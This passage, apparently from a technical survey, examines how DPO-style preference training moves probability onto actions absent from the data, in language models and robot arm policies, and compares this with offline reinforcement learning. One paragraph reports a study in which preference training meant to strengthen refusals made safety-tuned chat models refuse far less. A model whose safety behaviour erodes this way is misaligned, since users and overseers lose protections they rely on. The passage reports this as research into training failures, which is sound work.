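With $h = 1$ cm, $g = 0.5$ cm and $p = 0.9$, the mean moves 44 cm at $\beta = 0.1$ and 4.4 cm at $\beta = 1$, even though the action the judge preferred is only 0.5 cm from the one it rejected.

Because $g$ is in the denominator, the policy moves further when the two paths are more alike. A judge who becomes less certain as the paths get closer can offset this effect. If that judge's reward rises by $k$ per centimetre, the log-odds of the vote are $kg$, and the shift is $h^2k/\beta$ whatever the gap. But labels from a fixed rule or an operator's takeover stay one-sided however small the gap is, so they move the mean furthest.

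Showing the policy where to stop doesn't help much either. A judge might prefer a wider berth up to 10 cm but consider anything wider a detour. In pairs from beyond 10 cm, this judge would favour the path nearer the bottle. The difference in implicit reward depends on how far apart two paths are, not on where they lie, so these pairs have the same effect as dissenting votes about the inner paths. They limit the shift, but the balance of votes determines where the mean settles, which need not be anywhere near 10 cm.

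If the width can change as well, the mean need not move so far, because narrowing the distribution also widens the gap in log-probability. Suppose the mean starts midway between the two paths, the initial width is 1 cm, and plain gradient descent updates the mean (in centimetres) and the logarithm of the width. After the mean has moved $x$ centimetres, the width has shrunk to $e^{-x^2}$ centimetres. For $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training ends after the mean has moved about 1.3 cm, far less than 44 cm, and the width is 0.17 cm. However, the preferred path now lies six widths from the mean, and its density has fallen by a factor of tens of millions.

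### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models, defines likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training lowers the preference loss. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

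Earlier work attributed the drop in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the initial imitation phase. To rule most of these out, Razin and colleagues trained three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) with DPO, using a single prompt in each run. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected responses were one token each. The preferred token's probability still dropped in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

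The explanation resembles the speed example. A language model computes a vector $z$ from the prompt, its hidden embedding, and the logit of each token $a$ is the inner product of $z$ with a vector $v_a$ that belongs to the token. Raising the preferred logit relative to the rejected one moves $z$ along $v_{a^+}-v_{a^-}$. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any other token then changes in proportion to

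$$\langle v_a,\; v_{a^+}-v_{a^-}\rangle,$$

apart from a shift common to all of those tokens. The tokens that gain are those whose vectors point the way the preferred token differs from the rejected one. They need not resemble the preferred token itself.

A simplified model with one number per token shows why training a policy to prefer "No" to "Never" can favour "Yes". On a scale of agreement, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The step from "Never" to "No" is +0.5, towards agreement. Multiplying this step by each token's position changes the logits by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". Something similar can happen with the cup arm. Going from a lift with 20° of tilt to a level lift means rotating the wrist by 20°, and a policy that continues in the same direction tilts the cup the other way.

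For responses of several tokens, the hidden embeddings matter too, because each token is predicted from its own. Let $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle Z^+, Z^-\rangle - \lVert Z^+\rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When each response is a single token, the score is always zero because both tokens are predicted from the same embedding, so only the token vectors can explain displacement. The theory behind the score treats hidden embeddings as free parameters, which they aren't in a real network. It also gives a value of one to every coefficient in a group that Razin and colleagues found to be mostly positive.

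To test the score empirically, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

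The main experiment used models that already refused most harmful requests. For each prompt, Razin and colleagues drew two responses from the model, marked refusals as preferred to compliance, and broke ties with a reward model. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Although DPO training aimed only to increase refusals, it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training prompts, so poor generalisation to new prompts can't explain the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented it, which supports the view that near-identical pairs cause the drop.

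Robot data could easily contain many such pairs, because two action chunks drawn from the same policy in the same state will often differ by only a few degrees of wrist rotation. But CHES needs token sequences, so it doesn't carry over directly to a Gaussian policy. Even in a tokenised robot policy, the embeddings may be structured quite differently from those in a chat model.

Interactions between pairs can add to the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and others similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly changed that of unrelated responses. With many pairs, each pair's update also affected the responses in other pairs, which the paper offers as a possible cause of displacement. This fits badly with the idea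 that one pair is enough to cause displacement, but both results can hold because this one covers a single step and the other a whole training run. In the speed example, the preferred action also gains probability at first.

### Where the lost probability goes

In the examples so far, probability moves in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. Research on the "squeezing effect" describes probability moving instead to the response that the model already favours most. Ren and Sutherland first described this effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in plain multiclass logistic regression, so it does not require a large network. Lowering the probability of an already improbable class also lowers the probability of nearly all the other classes, while the most probable class gains.

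Lowering $\log\pi(a^-)$ by gradient descent reduces the rejected action's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and the last is rejected, a step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002, so the middle token loses about half its probability even though no one judged it.

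Within a single choice, DPO avoids this because the gradient for the preferred action contains the same proportional terms with the opposite sign, and they cancel exactly. This is why the unseen action's logit did not change in the table of separate scores. In a sequence of tokens, the terms cancel only through the first token where the two chunks differ. After that, the policy predicts each chunk's next token from a different history, and the rejected chunk's history gets only the downward push. A 56-token chunk can contain dozens of these unmatched pushes, which affect other histories through the shared weights.

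*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses squeezing to explain why preferred responses often become more probable early in DPO training and less probable later. As the rejected response becomes less probable, the side effects of pushing it down grow. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's contribution to the gradient can stay disproportionately large. A robot dataset that pairs good actions with artificially bad ones would be full of easy negatives.

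*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also proves that probability can flow to outputs that were likely at the start of training, and reports that the most likely output gained probability in its experiments. For a robot cloned from demonstrations, that output is usually something a person has shown it. Squeezing would then favour actions that are absent from the preference pairs but covered by the demonstrations, such as the slow detour around the bottle. Extrapolation along a feature can favour actions found in neither. I expect extrapolation to be more dangerous on a robot arm, but none of these papers compared the two.

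### One preference pair in a small tree

In their overoptimization study, Rafailov and colleagues built an experiment small enough to track every possible action sequence, so it can show where the probability goes. The environment is a tree with a single starting state and three actions in each state. An episode lasts three actions, which makes 27 possible sequences.

In one experiment, a small recurrent network first learned to imitate three demonstrations, each beginning with a different action. It was then trained on a single preference pair made from two of them. The experiment was repeated with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences outside the data, mostly onto a few of them. Both sequences in the pair, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability.

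The shift towards unseen actions depends on parameters that the network shares between states. In a tabular policy, which has an independent logit for each action in each state, training on the same pair would raise the probability of the preferred sequence towards 1. Training would favour that sequence's first action over the rejected one in the shared starting state, and would only raise the logits of its later actions.

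The results varied a good deal from run to run. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, and three repetitions gave noisy, differing curves. Rafailov and colleagues take the variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions, in line with their null-space result. Because of this variation, we can't tell from this experiment how often a particular unseen sequence ends up with the most probability. Training on a single pair is also an extreme case, chosen to make the effect visible.

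Cho and colleagues found a similar mixture in a small feed-forward network with four prompts and four responses per prompt. Two responses per prompt appeared in no pair, and DPO failed to suppress some of them for two of the four prompts. They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model for 100 passes over 1% of a preference dataset, and the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell steadily. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any one long answer has a tiny probability to begin with, so nearly all of the probability was always on other responses. The measurement also doesn't show whether the gains went to nonsense or to slightly better wording.

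### Is falling likelihood harmful?

Perhaps the preferred response ought to become less likely. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it should under the usual recipe. Their argument rests on an identity for the average implicit reward of actions drawn from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

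The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Engineers often train the reference to imitate the preferred responses. If it imitates them well, the preferred responses are samples from the reference, and their average log-probability has to fall when further training changes the policy.

The experiments are consistent with this. On the Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell when imitation came before DPO. Without the imitation phase, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. With CPL on a robot bin-picking dataset, implicit rewards likewise fell when imitation came first, but rose without it.

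The identity shows that the average must fall, but it holds for every policy that differs from the reference, including one that sweeps the cup off the table, so it can't distinguish improvement from damage. The average can also fall while the preferred action gains probability. In the earlier cup example, the exact KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of the level lift from 0.5 to 0.88, yet the average implicit reward under the reference is −0.22 because the other two lifts lose so much probability.

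It also doesn't explain why the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. If "No" had the highest reward, its probability would be higher than before at the exact optimum. Razin and colleagues saw similar drops in base models trained without the imitation phase, so imitation can't be the whole cause.

There is better evidence that a model can improve while the likelihood of preferred responses falls somewhat. In their overoptimization study, Rafailov and colleagues plotted this fall against how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the dataset's. The model's win rate rose at first as likelihood fell, then dropped as likelihood fell further. The researchers conclude that decreasing likelihoods are "not necessarily an issue for performance" and are even necessary for improvement. With loose KL budgets, the models performed best after about a quarter of the training data.

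*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separately measures how the upward and downward halves of the DPO update change the model. Early in training, the downward half, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, worked against the target behaviour outside the training distribution. Later it began to shape that behaviour, which the paper suggests may help DPO generalise better than imitation alone. If so, a remedy that removes the downward push would also remove some of that benefit.

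Other researchers are more concerned about displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that don't drive the preferred and rejected probabilities to zero together, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls likelihood displacement a critical issue. Knowing where the probability goes resolves much of the disagreement. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where many good answers exist. Their refusal experiment was different because compliance was the obvious alternative to refusal.

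For a continuous controller, a fall in the preferred action's likelihood is even less informative about where the probability went. Suppose a Gaussian policy starts centred on the preferred path with a width of 1 cm, and training moves it to a slightly better path 0.5 cm away and narrows it to 0.2 cm. The density at the preferred path drops by 78%, though nearly every command now lies within a centimetre of it. The density would also drop by 78% if the policy kept its original width and moved 1.74 cm towards an obstacle. An engineer who logs only the preferred action's likelihood can't distinguish these two policies, but could do so by sampling commands from each and measuring their distance from the recorded ones.

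## What has been observed in robot policies trained this way?

Researchers have fine-tuned several robot policies with DPO, and the results range from clear gains to near-total failure. Many recent policies generate actions by diffusion or flow matching. Experiments on these policies use a version of the loss that replaces probabilities with prediction errors, which introduces a new weakness.

### DPO for diffusion and flow policies

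To score an action, *FlowPRO* measures the flow-matching policy's training error on it. Draw some noise $\xi$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mix the noise with the action to get $a_t = (1-t)\xi + ta$. The straight path from the noise to the action has velocity $a-\xi$. The error is the average squared distance between that velocity and the one the policy predicts:

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\xi}\Big[\big\lVert v_\theta(s,a_t,t) - (a-\xi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

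A low error means that the policy's velocities lead from noise towards $a$, so $-\ell_\theta$ can stand in for the log-probability. The implicit reward becomes $\frac{\beta}{2}(\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_\theta)$, and the DPO loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\underbrace{\ell_{\text{ref}}(a^+)-\ell_\theta(a^+)}_{\text{improvement on preferred}} + \underbrace{\ell_\theta(a^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}_{\text{deterioration on rejected}}\big]\Big)\Big].$$

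*NORA-1.5* and Rho et al. combine the same four errors but multiply the result by a different constant. For a diffusion policy, the error measures how well the network removes noise from a corrupted action.

The two parts of this loss have very different limits. A squared error can't fall below zero, so the improvement on the preferred action can never exceed the error that the reference policy started with. The deterioration on the rejected action has no upper limit. Suppose the reference policy has an error of 0.10 on both actions, and $\beta = 3.5$, the value in *FlowPRO*:

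| Policy | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Perfect on the preferred action | 0 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Worse on both actions | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.19 |

The policy that got worse at both actions has by far the lowest loss. The loss doesn't have this asymmetry with exact densities, because a continuous policy can also raise the preferred action's density without limit by narrowing around it.

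A policy's errors also have no fixed total, so they can rise on all actions at once, whereas an action can lose probability only if other actions gain it. If the error rises on both actions in a pair, an engineer can tell that the policy has become worse at producing either, but not what it produces instead.

The formula does give a clue about the direction. At $t=0$ the mixture $a_t$ is pure noise, whichever action the policy is being scored on. For a given draw of noise, the policy therefore predicts a single velocity $v$ for both actions, and the difference between its two errors is

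$$\lVert v-(a^--\xi)\rVert^2 - \lVert v-(a^+-\xi)\rVert^2 = 2\,v\cdot(a^+-a^-) + \text{constant}.$$

This is linear in $v$. The loss keeps falling as the velocity grows in the direction from the rejected action to the preferred one, even when that velocity carries the sample past the preferred action. The Gaussian policy had the same problem. Later in the flow, the noisy versions of the two actions lie at different points, and the network can learn a different velocity for each. Whether the later steps bring an overshooting sample back depends on how the network generalises.

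### A flow policy that collapsed

The most direct claim about unseen actions comes from *FlowPRO* (June 2026), which warns that DPO-style training of flow-matching VLA models yields implausible commands that "drift far from both" the preferred and the rejected action. *FlowPRO* cites Guo and colleagues for this failure, but they studied language models, so the claim about robots rests on *FlowPRO*'s own experiments.

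In those experiments, an operator watches a robot with two six-joint arms and intervenes when it is about to fail. The robot then moves back to a state shortly before the mistake began. Objects may have moved since then, so the operator uses the earlier camera image, shown in a headset, to put everything back in place before steering the arms through the correct movement. In each preference pair, the robot's attempt is the rejected trajectory and the operator's is the preferred one. Both start from the same state, as DPO requires.

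After that first state the two trajectories separate, and each later state has only one action. For states on the failed attempt, *FlowPRO* constructs the missing preferred chunk. A smooth curve leads from the robot's position to the operator's path over the first 70% of the chunk, and the rest follows that path. Some "preferred" actions are therefore movements that nobody demonstrated. To keep them plausible, the method never starts a curve in the last second of a failed attempt, when a collision is most likely, and the paper reports no failures traceable to the curves. For states on the operator's path, and for the original demonstrations, the same action is both the preferred and the rejected one. The two halves of the DPO loss then cancel, and only the extra terms in FlowPRO's full loss have any effect.

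The robot had four tasks:

- PACK: insert two cosmetics containers into a holder.
- CAP: push a cap onto a pen in mid-air.
- USB: plug a USB lamp into a power strip.
- CASE: unzip a pencil case, put a pen inside and zip it up again.

After three rounds of collection and training, the full method (RPRO) succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task and the base model. The comparison across all four tasks did not include plain DPO, which was tested only in an ablation on PACK, after a single round with 40 trajectory pairs. RPRO adds to DPO an imitation term for the preferred actions and a regulariser that holds each action's implicit reward near zero. PRO adds only the regulariser. Each variant made 100 attempts with the containers in familiar positions and 100 with them in regions that the demonstrations never covered.

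| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| RPRO (DPO + imitation + regulariser) | 94% | 91% |
| PRO (DPO + regulariser) | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO + imitation | 87% | 70% |
| DPO | 13% | 5% |

Performance collapsed almost completely under plain DPO, and either addition to the loss prevented this. DPO with imitation did no better than imitation alone. It had three and five fewer successes per hundred attempts, differences that chance could easily produce. Training on the rejected actions clearly improved results only when the loss included both additions.

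The set-up probably made the collapse worse than it would be elsewhere. If the DPO variant drew on the same mixture of data, as its formula implies, the demonstrations and the operator's path had no influence on it, because their pairs cancel. All of its training then came from states on the robot's failed attempts. The published schedule for a round has 25,000 steps of 20 examples each, and 80% of the examples come from the new preference data. That makes 400,000 draws from 40 trajectory pairs. With more varied pairs or a shorter run, plain DPO might do much less damage.

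*FlowPRO* plots the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected actions during training. Under plain DPO, the preferred action's implicit reward fell to the order of −100 and the rejected action's stayed even lower, so the policy had become worse than the reference at reproducing both. We would expect this if the policy's actions had moved away from the recorded pair, though *FlowPRO* did not measure that distance. The fall in rewards is better evidence of drift than a low success rate, which could also come from hesitating or repeating old mistakes.

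An implicit reward of −100 can't be converted to a distance without knowing whether the code sums or averages the squared error. With $\beta = 3.5$, that reward means the squared error rose by about 57. An action chunk for two arms contains about 1,000 numbers. If the error is a sum over all of them, as the formula suggests, the extra error is about 0.24 per number, in units of the noise's standard deviation. If the code averages over them, as training code often does, it is about 7.6. The smaller value might look like slightly unsteady movement, while the larger would probably put the command far outside anything in the data. The policy still packed both containers in 13 of 100 attempts, so not all of its movements can have been wild.

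When the loss also included imitation, the preferred action's implicit reward stayed high and only the rejected action's implicit reward diverged. *FlowPRO* argues that this divergence contaminates the actions the policy produces and accounts for the gap between 91% and 70% success in new positions, but this too is inferred from success rates.

### Instability over repeated rounds

Rho and colleagues encountered a similar problem with the DPO baseline they built to compare with their steering method. In simulation, they repeatedly ran a diffusion policy, ranked its attempts and trained it on the rankings. They report that the plain DPO loss was unstable, and that it could fall only because error rose on rejected samples, without error falling on preferred ones.

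Their remedy was a cap. Let $\Delta^+$ be the improvement on the preferred sample and $\Delta^-$ the deterioration on the rejected one. The capped loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta^+ + \min(\Delta^-,\kappa)]\big) + \lambda\,\text{SmoothL1}\big(\max(\Delta^--\kappa,\,0)\big),$$

with $\kappa = 0.02$ and $\beta = \lambda = 1$. Once the error on the rejected sample has risen by 0.02, any further rise no longer lowers the first term. The second term is a penalty that grows with the excess, quadratically at first and then linearly.

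With these values, the loss keeps little of the original contrast between the two samples. The rejected sample alone can lower the first term only from 0.693 to 0.683. If the reference policy's error on the preferred sample is also only a few hundredths, the sigmoid stays close to one half throughout training. The policy then mostly learns to imitate the preferred samples, with a short push away from the rejected ones.

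The capped baseline moved the robot's behaviour in the preferred direction on three simulated tasks, but consistently less than Rho and colleagues' method did. The cap may be part of the reason, since it limits how strongly training pushes the policy away from rejected behaviour.

Rho and colleagues describe the instability but show no training run without the cap. They also clipped gradients, averaged the network's weights over time and replaced the reference policy in every round. They credit the improvement to these measures as a group, so the cap's own contribution is unknown. Their random pairing of preferred and rejected samples may also have caused trouble. The constant $Z(s)$ cancels in the DPO derivation only if both actions in a pair come from the same state, which random pairing does not guarantee.

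The lopsided error can't be the only cause of instability, because policies with exact token probabilities have also had trouble training with DPO. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with their own method, which trains a VLA model inside a learned video simulator. Their model outputs discrete action tokens. On a simulated block-stacking task, they collected 128 new attempts before each round of training. DPO failed to improve from round to round, which they attribute to unstable training.

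### Where DPO helped

In a single round, the same model did benefit from DPO. Zhu and colleagues let it attempt four simulated manipulation tasks and paired successful attempts with failed ones. Average success rose from 33.6% to 37.3% with 128 collected attempts, and to 42.4% with 1,280. No task's success rate fell below the base policy's. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece over a peg with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 60%, a difference of only two successes in 30 trials.

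*NORA-1.5* used the flow-matching form of DPO, with no cap or imitation term in the published loss, and its policy did not collapse. In the SimplerEnv simulator, the average success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.8% when the images resembled the real scene, and from 70.7% to 71.9% when lighting, backgrounds and textures varied. On the LIBERO benchmark, where the starting policy already had a 94.5% success rate, the gain was half a percentage point.

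The source of the pairs might explain why this policy survived and FlowPRO's did not. *NORA-1.5* samples both actions from the policy and ranks them partly by their distance from an expert's action. If the samples scatter around that action, the preferred action is further left in some pairs and further right in others. The pushes along $a^+-a^-$ then largely cancel, much as dissenting votes limited the shift of the Gaussian policy. In FlowPRO's data, the pairs from one failed attempt all point from the robot's mistake towards the operator's path, so their pushes add up.

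The ablations in *NORA-1.5* give this explanation only weak support. With realistic images, ranking only by distance from the expert's action gave 81.2%, while ranking only by predicted progress towards the final goal gave 76.4%, below the starting policy. With varied visuals, however, both rankings gave 72.5%. The two papers also differ in their models, tasks and amounts of data, and neither tested how the direction of the pairs affects drift.

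The real-robot gains in *NORA-1.5* come from a different version of the model, which outputs tokens and is trained with the ordinary DPO loss. Over 13 pick-and-place tasks with ten trials each, successes rose from 74 to 91 out of 130. That is a larger rise than chance would usually produce, but 91 was the best result from three ways of ranking the actions in each pair. The other two gave 80 and 75 successes, so the gain depended heavily on the ranking method.

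This robot also moved more directly, with fewer pauses and zigzags. It needed an average of 7.0 action chunks to grasp the target instead of 9.7. Preference training can evidently make a robot's movements more regular, at least when the ranking is good.

### Unfamiliar scenes

DPO's record is worse when the scene changes. Zhu and colleagues altered three of their simulated tasks: they moved the peg to random positions, replaced the table's background with a grey one, and gave a red base the look of dark wood. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, had earlier tested nearly the same changes on a related model. Both teams report success rates for the base policy and after DPO:

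| Change | Zhu and colleagues: base | After DPO | Xia and colleagues: base | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 14.1% | 16.4% | 12% | 14% |
| Background | 46.1% | 34.4% | 42% | 26% |
| Texture | 10.9% | 7.8% | 10% | 2% |
| Mean | 23.7% | 19.5% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

In both studies, DPO helped slightly when an object moved and hurt when the scene looked different. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO made their policy rely on accidental visual cues. In their data, most of the drop in the average comes from the grey background, where successes fell from 59 to 44 if the policy was given the usual 128 attempts. The difference between the two averages is only about one and a half standard errors, so their result alone would not be convincing. The matching pattern in the other study makes it more credible, although the two studies share an author and use the same tasks.

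One weakness of Xia and colleagues' DPO baseline is that they made the rejected actions by adding random noise to the base policy's predictions. If the noise is large, these actions would be the "easy negatives" that can distort the gradient. Xia and colleagues' simpler explanation is that artificial errors don't teach a robot to avoid the mistakes it really makes.

Even in familiar scenes, the DPO baseline averaged 37.0% over four tasks, compared with 40.5% for the base policy. Two methods that only imitated the new data also fell below the base policy, to 39.0% and 39.5%, so part of DPO's drop may come from the new data rather than the loss.

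For their own method, which they call human-assisted action preference optimization, Xia and colleagues gave up pairs altogether. A robot usually can't undo what it has done, they argue, so good and bad actions from the same state are hard to collect. When a person takes over, the method labels the robot's last ten actions as undesirable. The demonstrations and the person's corrections count as desirable. With $\hat r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, training maximises

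$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\hat r - z_0)\ \text{ for desirable actions}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-\hat r)\ \text{ for undesirable ones},$$

where $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ emphasise desirable actions that the policy predicts badly and undesirable ones that it comes close to.

This method scores each action against $z_0$ rather than against a paired action, so a policy that lowered the probability of every recorded action would lose score on the desirable ones. It averaged 48% success in the familiar simulated scenes and 28% in the altered ones, better than the base policy in both. On a real insertion task, it raised success from 65% to 85% over 20 trials. It differs from the DPO baseline in both data and loss, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference in results.

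### Preferences over whole trajectories

GRAPE, a 2024 method by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, applies DPO to complete attempts, so it does not need paired actions at every state. It adds up $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over all the steps of each attempt and compares the totals. *FlowPRO* points out that this constrains only the sum. A policy can make one preferred action much less likely and compensate at another step, so the loss restricts individual actions even less than ordinary DPO does.

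Xia and colleagues tested a version that forms preferred and rejected samples from the timing of human interventions, and the results were mixed. In simulation, its success rate averaged 41.5% in familiar scenes, one point above the base policy, and 19.3% in altered scenes, two points below it. With another base model, π0-FAST, success fell from 68% to 48% on a coffee-making task and from 64% to 52% on block stacking. On the real robot, success rose from 65% to 75%. It also rose in all three altered scenes, most with a new texture (from 25% to 45%). Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 trials.

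*FlowPRO* also includes a trajectory-level baseline, which succeeded in 87% to 95% of attempts after three rounds. However, this baseline replaces GRAPE's DPO loss with FlowPRO's regularised loss and adds imitation, so we can infer little from its good results about GRAPE itself, or about what DPO does without those additions.

### What the studies measured

None of these five papers sampled actions from a DPO-trained policy in recorded states and measured how far they lay from the actions in the pairs. The closest substitutes are these:

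| Study | What it measured besides task success | Unfamiliar conditions it tested |
|---|---|---|
| *FlowPRO* | Prediction error on the pairs' own actions | New object positions |
| Rho and colleagues | How far behaviour moved in the preferred direction | None for the DPO baseline |
| Zhu and colleagues | Length of successful attempts | New positions, backgrounds and textures |
| *NORA-1.5* | Chunks needed for a grasp, and the gripper's path | New objects, instructions and visuals |
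| Xia and colleagues | How often people had to intervene, for their own method only | New positions, backgrounds and textures |

In *FlowPRO*, "out of distribution" means that the containers start in new positions. The altered scenes in the other papers are also unseen states. A robot can fail in such a scene with an ordinary movement, such as lowering the square piece where the peg used to be. It can also succeed in a familiar scene with an unseen action, such as packing a container with a wrist turn that appears nowhere in its data. Success rates therefore don't show whether a policy's actions were unseen.

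## How does this differ from extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed log of actions and the rewards that followed. These policies can also favour actions that aren't in the log, a problem researchers had studied for years before DPO appeared. It usually happens because training relies on a wrong estimate of how good an unseen action is. Training with a direct preference loss doesn't use such an estimate, so the remedies from offline reinforcement learning only partly apply.

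### How one wrong value spreads

Each entry in the log is a transition $(s,a,r,s')$: a state, the robot's action, the reward and the next state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning trains a network to match the target

$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a'),$$

where $\theta'$ is a slowly updated copy of the network's weights. This step is the Bellman backup. The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, which is why researchers speak of bootstrapping. The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum runs over every action the arm could take in $s'$, recorded or not.

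Suppose a lift earns no reward and brings the cup to just below the shelf, where the best action is worth 1. An unseen action there is also worth 1, but the network estimates its value as 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the lift should be 0.99, but it is 9.9, and training treats that number as if it were data. The action before the lift then gets a target of about 9.8. After ten backups, the overestimate is still about 8.1, even if the log covers all those earlier states well.

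The error can also grow. In a state where no action earns a reward and the recorded action does not move the arm, each backup should shrink a positive estimate by 1%. If the network always values some unseen action 10% above the recorded one, each backup instead multiplies the estimate by $0.99 \times 1.1 = 1.089$. After 100 backups, the estimate is about 5,000 times as large.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and trace it to three related factors. The data may contain nothing similar to the action being evaluated. The data may also misrepresent the probabilities of an action's outcomes. For example, if a grip slips half the time but the log contains only one attempt, which succeeded, Q-learning treats the grip as certain to hold. Finally, because training weights each action by how often it appears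 in the log, the network may fit a rare action poorly even when the current policy favours it.

### Why the maximum finds the errors

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation even when the errors average zero. If ten actions have equal true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions, it is too high by about 2.5. If errors like those of the ten actions recur in every state of a long task, with a discount factor of 0.99, the bias $b$ settles at about 152, the solution of $b = 0.99\,(b + 1.54)$.

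Unseen actions are especially likely to have the highest estimate because their errors tend to be larger. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for ten recorded actions and 1 for ten unseen ones, an unseen action has the highest estimate more than 99% of the time, even when all twenty actions are equally good.

A robot that learns by trial and error would soon correct an overestimate of an action's value, because it would try the action and record a disappointing reward. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such overestimates can even help exploration. A robot that learns only from a fixed log can't try the action during training, so nothing corrects the overestimate.

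They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an algorithm called DDPG. DDPG trains one network, the critic, to estimate $Q$, and another, the actor, to output the action that the critic rates highest. The experiments used three kinds of data:

- everything that one DDPG agent did in a million steps with strong exploration noise
- the growing dataset of an agent still in training, which a second agent learned from at the same time without choosing any actions
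- a million transitions from an agent that had already mastered the task.

In all three cases, the passive agent, which could only learn from the log, did much worse than the active agent that produced it. The shared dataset gives the clearest evidence, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The passive agent still did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. When given expert data, the passive agent quickly abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

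Continuous actions make the problem worse, but it also occurs with discrete ones. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the experiment on Atari games, which have a small set of discrete actions. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had generated the data.

### The two failures side by side

| | Offline Q-learning | Direct preference loss |
|---|---|---|
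| What training fits | The value of each recorded action | The relative probability of recorded actions |
| Unseen actions in the loss | Enter the target through the maximum | Never appear |
| Origin of the error | A value estimate is too high | Nothing fixes the unseen action's probability |
| Why the unseen action wins | The maximum selects it | Shared weights raise its score, and it takes up probability that recorded actions lose |
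| How the error spreads | Backwards, from later states to earlier ones | Across actions, and to states that the network treats as similar |
| What would correct it | A trial of the action, with its reward | A judgment on the action |

Q-learning chooses the cup arm's fast sweep only if the network overestimates the sweep's value, so better value estimates would solve the problem. A preference loss can lead to the same sweep even with perfect labels for the two lifts.

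The failures also look different during training. Fujimoto and colleagues could see the critic's values diverge, whereas in DPO the loss falls as expected. The likelihood of the preferred actions may also drop, but this may be harmless.

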